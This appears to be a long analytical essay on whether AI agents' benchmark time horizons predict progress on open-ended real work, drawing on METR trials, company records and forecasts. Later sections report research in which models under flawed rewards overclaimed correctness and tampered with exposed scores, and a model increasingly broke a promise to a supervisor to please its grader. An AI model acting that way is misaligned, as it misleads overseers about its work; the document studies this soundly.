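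The same study has some evidence that people hand over more demanding work as agents improve. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI also found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

More frequent use alone could produce nearly all of the tenfold rise, because people who use an agent more often have more chances to submit a long request. If one request in 1,000 is that long, someone who makes ten requests has a 1% chance of submitting at least one, and someone who makes 100 has a 9.5% chance. Johnston and colleagues report that use grew quickly, at least within OpenAI, where the median researcher's agents and chatbots produced more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025.

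A move to longer tasks also affects OpenAI's comparison less than a move to harder tasks of the same length, because OpenAI compares tasks within length bands. A researcher who starts delegating ten-hour projects doesn't lower the success rate on three-hour ones. The rate would fall if the researcher's three-hour requests changed from routine fixes to, say, finding out why a training run gives strange results. Grouping tasks by length doesn't separate out that change in difficulty, and neither report gives success rates by both length and difficulty.

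OpenAI could separate the agents' progress from these changes by saving a random sample of its researchers' requests, along with the code as it stood, and giving the same requests to each new agent. That would hold the tasks and instructions fixed, though it would miss any help that people gave along the way. To measure how well agents do research work as a whole, the sample would also need tasks that staff kept for themselves. Without such a sample, the company records are moderately good evidence that agents perform worse on real research tasks than on METR's benchmark, but weak evidence about whether agents are improving more slowly on those tasks.

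## Effects of agents on what organisations produce

Agents' success rate on delegated tasks doesn't measure how much more a company gets done. An agent can finish dozens of tasks that nobody needed, or fail at a project and still leave a draft that saves someone a week of work. The increase in output is harder to measure than the success rate because it requires estimating what people would have produced without AI. METR has been trying to do this since early 2025.

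### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR experiment with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew well. The average project was more than ten years old and had over a million lines of code. The developers listed tasks they meant to do anyway and predicted how much AI would speed up each one. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Random assignment avoids the main problem with company records, which is that developers can choose to use AI only on tasks that suit it.

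The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, when METR's longest measured horizon was under two hours. Horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the code, but the developers in the trial already knew theirs. A one-hour horizon would equal 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the code, going by the ratios METR found for repairs to its own software. This difference may partly explain why tools that did well on benchmarks slowed experts down.

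### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, later round | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
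| New recruits, later round | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. The change among the returning developers is more informative. Their estimated task time went from 19% longer with AI than without it to 18% shorter, so their speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, rose by a factor of about 1.45. If the two estimates are independent, a change that large would occur by chance only about one time in 40.

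METR nevertheless calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

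If developers keep a few tasks out of a study, the results can leave out most of the time AI saves. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, or by 31%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the study, METR records a fall from 70 hours to 63, or 10%.

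METR therefore regards its estimates as likely lower bounds. The bias should grow as AI improves, because developers will have more reason to hold tasks back, so a series of such trials would understate the trend as well as the level. One developer also completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) now describes the method as unreliable. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own but would also make the work more like a benchmark.

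### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

Transcripts of people's sessions with agents are a cheaper source of evidence, and nobody has to work without AI to supply them. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5.

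The METR researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as soft upper bounds on the gain in productivity, because people use agents for extras they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, these extras made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If they were worthless, a fourfold time saving would shrink to about twofold. The judge's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against.

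Survey answers show a similar difference between speed and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The trial that measured a slowdown was under way in March 2025. The survey respondents and trial participants did different work, but the trial's result makes self-reports weak evidence of the size of the gain. They are also weak evidence of its growth if people's enthusiasm is growing too.

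Epoch AI applied METR's transcript method to finished code, estimating how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would take an engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. If the estimates are roughly right, agents must be doing a good deal of the work on those days.

### How one slow step limits a project

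Most projects include steps that agents can't yet speed up. If a share $p$ of a project's time goes on steps that AI makes $m$ times faster, and the rest is unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/m}$$

The work an agent doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of programming and testing and 20 days of deciding what to build. An agent that makes the programming and testing ten times faster cuts the project to 8 + 20 = 28 days, making it about 3.6 times faster. If the agent became twice as fast again at that work, the project would still take 24 days. Halving the decision time instead would cut it to 18 days.

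A single step that no program can check may hold back a project made up mostly of checkable work. The time horizon measured on benchmarks could keep doubling with little effect on what organisations produce until agents also improved at that step.

Checking can also become a slow step. If people need ten days to review what the agent produced, the example project takes 38 days and is only 2.6 times faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused all of the growth.

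Anthropic's own code output gives a sense of how far the bottleneck matters in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they used to, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, who led the 2025 time-horizon paper, estimated what it implies for research. Kwa used an economic model in which code can partly substitute for other work:

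$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ the amount of code, $q_o$ the amount of other work, and $\beta$ the share of time researchers spend coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and the amount of other work stays constant, eight times as much code multiplies output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

If code could not substitute for other work at all, researchers who spend half their time on other work could at most double the number of projects they finish, so they would need at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced far more than that. Either the extra code replaces some careful thinking, for example by letting researchers test ideas they would once have had to choose between, or much of it adds little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions.

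### How output can rise without autonomous agents

Agents can also raise output on work they would fail at alone, because people still choose the goals and discard the bad results. For example, if one idea in 20 works and nobody can tell in advance which, a laboratory that tests 20 ideas a month will find one that works, on average. If agents do the programming and the researchers can test 60 ideas a month, they will find three. Output triples, although an agent asked to run the laboratory might still produce nothing of value. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations are therefore compatible with a large speed-up in research.

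Whether an unreliable agent saves time depends on how long people spend checking its work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. Suppose a researcher gives such an agent a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task personally if the agent fails. The researcher spends 0.33 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 1.95 hours on average, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If instructions and checking take 90 minutes, the average rises to 3.12 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. Open-ended work usually takes longer to check, so agents may save less time on it even where they succeed equally often.

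National statistics can't show how far agents' abilities carry over to open-ended work. In 2025, Anthropic extrapolated from time saved on individual tasks to an extra 1.8 percentage points of US productivity growth a year. But actual growth also depends on investment and on how many firms adopt AI, and growth figures don't separate checkable work from open-ended work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

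An AI company is a more direct test, because it uses agents heavily and its main product is better AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not try those models.

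Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this figure a substantially uncertain guess. If the figure is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI.

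The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

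Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check why METR settled on 2 instead of 1.4, or on 80%, but forecasters have already shortened their timelines because of the report.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, overall progress may not have sped up as much, because experiments still have to wait for computing time and many fail. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If METR's estimates are right, agents have sped up a largely open-ended activity that they can't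 carry out alone.

However, METR measured the result of that activity with benchmarks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The assessment is therefore evidence that the trend on checkable tasks has steepened, at least at Anthropic, but it provides little evidence of how fast the models themselves are improving at open-ended work.

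### Rival explanations for the acceleration

Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview may score unusually high because it is larger than Anthropic's earlier models, in which case progress could slow again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that such a jump could explain the results of the public models alone, but argues that it doesn't explain those of the newer unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before.

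Anthropic may also have been late to benefit from a training method that other developers already used. A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large part at that time, and thinks AI became the main cause later, but some of its evidence for this is redacted.

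METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out a role for the compute used in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for experiments, and models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both double, so does progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's direct help. Hiring could account for some of the rest, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

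These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If there was a single jump, progress should fall back towards its old rate. If there was a late switch to a better training method, progress would continue at the new, faster rate without accelerating. If AI is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, unless a bottleneck slows it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of computing power does not yet prevent extra labour from speeding up research, but thinks that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

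## Whether training on checkable tasks improves other work

Anthropic's recent acceleration may have come from a late switch to a better training method, reinforcement learning. The fourth assumption, that the gap between the benchmark and open-ended work stays stable, depends on how much this training improves work it doesn't reward. Let $s$ be the number of times the horizon on open-ended work doubles for each doubling on the benchmark. The gap is stable if $s$ is 1, widens if $s$ is lower and narrows if it is higher. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and $s$ is one half, the horizon on open-ended work doubles every 7.2 months.

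### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods they then use to make the model more useful: imitating good answers (supervised finetuning), learning from people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.

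Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards repeats a simple loop. The model attempts a task several times, a program marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and an update to the model makes the better attempts more likely. A basic version weights each attempt by how far its mark $r_i$ is from the group's average mark $\bar{r}$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The update then makes each passing attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. This requires a program that checks solutions, but nobody has to supply a correct solution.

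If all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets both passes and failures in only about 8% of groups of eight, while one that succeeds 20% of the time gets both in 83%. The method therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally.

Training also needs a great many marks. For example, eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks require 800,000 marks. A program that takes one second per attempt, running on 1,000 machines, would finish in under 15 minutes. Experts who take 15 minutes per attempt would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. If work is slow to judge, the marks might arrive too late to be useful, and poorly specified work needs someone to play the client and answer the model's questions.

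### Why benchmark scores may rise faster than other skills

A program can score the benchmark's tasks, so developers can train models on similar ones, as METR acknowledges. The models may then learn habits, such as guessing which unusual inputs a hidden test will try, that help mainly on tasks of this kind.

A fixed amount of training on checkable tasks would lengthen benchmark horizons once without changing the later trend. For the benchmark to keep improving faster than other work, each generation of models must get more of this training than the last. That has probably been happening, because developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning since 2024. The benchmark's doubling time has fallen from METR's first estimate of seven months to about 3.6 months. If the whole speed-up came from skills that only help on checkable tasks, and the older trend applied to all work, $s$ would now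 be about 3.6/7, or roughly one half. If the training also taught general skills, $s$ would be higher.

### Greenblatt's claim about easily checked software

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt argued in spring 2026 that agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy to verify and require few new ideas. Greenblatt put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and had expected it to be only about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt thought horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. OpenAI's figures suggest a gap of about 12 times, though a difference in whose hours are counted could explain why it is larger.

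Greenblatt spent an hour or two on instructions, then ran agents on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, improving something already well optimised, a similar set-up made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones deserved time. These are one researcher's estimates of undisclosed tasks, but they agree with Epoch AI's finding that agents struggled to invent a training method even when a program could score it.

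According to Greenblatt, developers can use an easy check for training, and the agent can use it while working, by writing tests and improving its solution until they pass. Removing the agent's check seems to matter much more than then removing the developer's too. If so, much of the advantage on easily checked tasks comes from the agent being able to check its work as it goes, and a shorter time horizon on other tasks doesn't show that the training failed to build general skills.

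An agent that catches its mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the result, an agent that never notices its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. If tests let it catch and correct 95% of its mistakes, only one step in 2,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 1,390 steps, 20 times as many. Raising the share caught from 95% to 97.5% doubles the number of steps, just as raising it from 0% to 50% does.

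Steady progress in catching mistakes can therefore make horizons grow faster and faster. Greenblatt believes this has already begun on easily checked software tasks. It would start later on work where mistakes are hard to see, so the gap in horizons between the two kinds of work could widen for years even if agents' skills transferred perfectly. The gap could then narrow once agents learned to recognise their mistakes in the second kind too.

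However, some of these projects may be long only in total hours. If a large team could finish a project by giving each person a small, separately tested piece, the project would count as many shorter tasks under METR's definition. Part of the 20-fold gap might then come from how Greenblatt measures length.

Greenblatt also thinks agents' taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. One possible reason is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. Greenblatt guesses pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If horizons on work that depends on judgment kept pace only with pretraining, $s$ would be between a third and a half, and those horizons would double every 7 to 11 months. But Greenblatt expected especially fast pretraining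 progress in 2026, which could have raised $s$.

### A proof with 17 million checked lines

Mathematics shows what agents can do when a program checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

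Lean catches every invalid step, so in the calculation above, the length of an argument hardly limits its reliability. The result also goes beyond Greenblatt's tasks, because solving the best-known open problem in mathematics required new ideas. A reliable check may let an AI model try many more ideas than a person could and discard the ones that fail. But Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the strategy alone.

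Lean also doesn't measure whether a proof is short or easy to understand. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Lean accepts both. Training that rewards only correctness doesn't favor the shorter one. In open-ended work such as explaining a result or choosing the next problem, these unmeasured qualities may be most of the value. The proof is therefore strong evidence about the level of ability on checkable work but very little evidence about $s$.

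### How untargeted skills spread

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on mathematics alone and tested it in other fields. The model generalised well when trained with reinforcement learning, but often lost general abilities when trained with supervised finetuning. They also compared more than 20 published models tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields.

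The controlled experiment is better evidence about reinforcement learning than the comparison of published models, which differed in many other ways. It weakens the view that training on mathematics teaches only mathematics. But the tests, which covered science questions, coding, planning and following instructions, mostly had fixed answers or rules. The results show transfer from one kind of checkable task to another. They do not show whether a model also gets better at writing an essay or advising a client.

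The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price developed to describe natural selection, helps explain how a skill can spread when no reward targets it. If a trait doesn't otherwise change during copying, its average level changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

$z$ is the trait, $w$ is how strongly selection favours the individuals that have it, and bars mark averages. For a model, the individuals are its attempts at a task. Suppose it writes a plan in half its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of attempts with a plan and 40% of those without. The covariance between having a plan and succeeding is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the average success rate is 0.50. If training copied attempts in proportion to success, the share with a plan would rise by 0.05/0.50, or 10 percentage points, even though the program doesn't check for plans.

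Planning probably helps with open-ended work too, so this transfer would be useful. But a habit of overconfidently claiming success would also spread if it occurred more often in passing attempts than in failing ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track such "hitchhikers", traits that spread without the reward explicitly targeting them. They could raise or lower $s$, depending on whether the habits that help pass a check also help when there is no check.

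Rewards that involve more judgment can also have broad effects. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, in fields including health, science and education. On more than 80% of the 50-plus benchmarks of beneficial behaviour, the models did better than a baseline given the same computing power. The gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This is encouraging for tasks such as giving advice, where quality depends partly on honesty about risk, but the benchmarks measure how models behave, not how long a project they can complete.

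### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can also make open-ended work partly checkable with a rubric, which lists separate requirements. Another AI model judges whether an answer meets each one. For a question about chest pain, one requirement might be to explain when to call an ambulance.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than training on a single overall rating from a model judge. Rubrics can therefore extend reinforcement learning to some kinds of advice. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that kind of grading. A stronger test would have doctors compare the answers without seeing a rubric.

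A rubric also gives partial credit, which can let a model resume learning when every attempt fails. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a 2018 experiment in AI safety. Each model had three attempts, which were graded against 14 requirements for a correct version. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so bad that even the rubric could hardly have distinguished the better ones from the worse ones, so in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on.

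The set of tasks that developers can usefully train on may therefore grow as models improve, which favours convergence. But this task was to reproduce an experiment from a published paper, and the author could list 14 requirements because a correct version already existed. Nobody can write such a list for a research direction that no one has tried, and many bad ideas would pass a rubric that only required a clear hypothesis and a sensible budget.

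Better judges could help with reports and spreadsheets. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model checked claims in its own work against the source files, without seeing the answers or the grading rubric. The model produced ten versions of each piece of work. One part of the system investigated claims that differed between versions, and another looked for errors in what all ten had in common. Across five benchmarks, the average score was higher than for a single attempt, by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

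On tasks from banking, law and consulting, 34% of the values that appeared in all ten versions of Claude Opus 4.8's work were incorrect. When the versions disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Training that rewarded agreement between a model's own answers would therefore reinforce many shared errors. Checking the evidence works better than relying on agreement, but Zhang and colleagues used it to improve finished work without retraining the model. Their study shows that an evidence-checking judge can raise performance, but not that it speeds up improvement between model generations.

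Splitting work into parts also has a limit, because every number in a market report can match its source while the report answers the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues' system also compares the work with the instructions to find requirements that every version missed, but it won't find a requirement that the client left out, even if it is the most important one.

Random mistakes by a judge mostly slow training down. If a judge accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, an improvement in quality raises the average mark only 40% as much as it would with a perfect check. Detecting the same improvement then takes about six times as many attempts ($1/0.4^2$). A developer can pay for more attempts, so progress could continue.

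Systematic mistakes are worse, because more training makes the model better at exploiting them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with flawed rewards. Models learned to overclaim that their answers were correct, copy text to raise an automatic score, or change an exposed score directly. In some cases the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while these shortcuts became more common. A forecaster who saw only that score would overestimate $s$.

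### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and acting accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to detect it is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

An ordinary test can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that avoids cheating because its developers don't want it to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences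 were reversed. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The researchers compared an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
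|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in choices unrelated to honesty, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also tested the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. After that training, the difference in behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

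These results come mainly from one training run of an old model, and the trend varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but checkable rewards evidently do not automatically make a model more focused on satisfying the grader.

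The variety of training could also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to hypothesize that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was rare at first. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help researchers test such hypotheses on real models.

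Variety could have this effect because it reduces how often a trick that works in only one environment can be rewarded. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over ten environments. Such a trick can earn a reward in 100 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can earn one in all 1,000. With 1,000 environments, each trick can earn a reward in only one round, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn one in all 1,000.

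The same reasoning applies to planning carefully and checking one's work. Varied training should therefore strengthen both the general skills that help with open-ended work and the habit of pleasing a grader. When an expert reviews the result carefully, the skills and the habit may have much the same effect, because the best way to please a good reviewer is to do good work. When the reviewer can't tell good work from bad, a reward-seeking model has reason to improve how the work looks instead. In the shadow evaluations, agents answered criticism by adding caveats rather than changing the research. This fits reward-seeking, but poor judgment could also explain it.

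### Where developers put their effort

Even if skills spread well, progress on open-ended work also depends on what developers choose to train on. A programming environment costs little to run a million times and gives a clear result, so a team under pressure to show progress has good reason to build another one. That pushes $s$ down. But companies also want to sell AI for law, finance and management, and as programming scores approach their maximum, a further gain in programming may be worth less than a moderate gain on reports or advice. Developers could therefore shift training towards open-ended work without any new discovery, though the rewards would still come from imperfect judges.

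A developer could measure the effect of its own training much more directly than outsiders can. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late versions from one training run, which had the same pretraining but different amounts of reinforcement learning. The developer could give two such versions the same open-ended tasks and have experts grade the results without knowing which version produced them. If the horizon doubled twice on the benchmark and once on the open-ended tasks, $s$ for that stage of training would be one half. Repeating this with each new model would show whether $s$ was rising as rubrics and judges improved. The developer could reuse old tasks even if they had leaked into the pretraining data, because both versions would have read the same text.

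## How forecasters get from horizons to real work

Forecasters have no such measurement of $s$, so they have to guess how progress on benchmarks relates to progress on real work. Some add months to their forecasts to account for the difference, and others require a longer time horizon. Several recent forecasts don't use time horizons, but they still rely on some link between test scores and real work.

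### What the guess is worth in months

Suppose the benchmark horizon is $H$ and doubles every $d$ months. If a job requires a horizon of $R$, and horizons on that job are $g$ times shorter than on the benchmark, the wait is

$$T = d \log_2\frac{gR}{H}$$

Kinniment and colleagues report a time horizon of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work year (2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, in September 2028. A tenfold gap between horizons on checkable tasks and open-ended work would add 12 months. If the doubling time were seven months, reaching a work year would take 43 months, and the same gap would add 23.

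Some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last, because going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one hour to two. In one version, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings then fit into 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon reaches a work year after 17 months on this curve. A tenfold gap adds less than six months, so the shape of the curve can matter more than the gap.

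### Adding months for each gap

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding, and then AI research, during 2027. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scores. They extended past scores along an S-shaped curve and expected agents to match the best people on these tasks in 2026. They then listed what the benchmark leaves out and estimated how many months of progress, at 2024's pace, would close each gap. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

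| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

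The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The full forecast draws each gap from a wide distribution and shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research. Its median dates are December 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median as January 2032, or November 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model.

The third row covers the step from checkable to open-ended work. Lifland guessed that taking away an agent's intermediate scores would add a delay of 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because much real work is harder still to evaluate, then kept only 10% to 50% of the result because agents able to do huge coding projects would already have closed most of the gap. This gives a range of about 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of six.

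Jurkovic had data showing that agents' best success rates on METR's messier tasks lagged those on tidier ones by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and by seven months for longer tasks. Jurkovic's other reasoning pointed to a lag of 6 to 12 months. The final median estimate was still three months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over well.

The gap method makes the benchmark's omissions explicit, because forecasters list the missing kinds of work and add time for them. But adding a fixed number of months assumes that the gap stays the same. At the 4.5-month doubling time Lifland and Jurkovic used, a six-month gap means horizons are 2.5 times shorter on vaguely described work than on the benchmark, and FutureSearch's 18.3-month gap means they are 17 times shorter. If horizons on such work doubled only every nine months, they would fall another two doublings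 behind during the 18 months Lifland allowed for longer tasks, and making those up would take another 18 months.

Lifland's allowances for large codebases, vague work, interacting projects and company-specific skills total 12 months. That is close to the delay in OpenAI's records, where delegated tasks were about 13 months behind METR's benchmark at 50% success. This is a rough check, and the agreement may be luck. Few of the delegated tasks were very open-ended, and a difference in whose hours the two organisations count could account for the whole delay.

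*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. It also includes the reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for anything else, which is small if the objection is right. A bug in the code also made the median about nine months too early, which is more than Lifland's whole allowance for vague work.

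### Setting a required horizon

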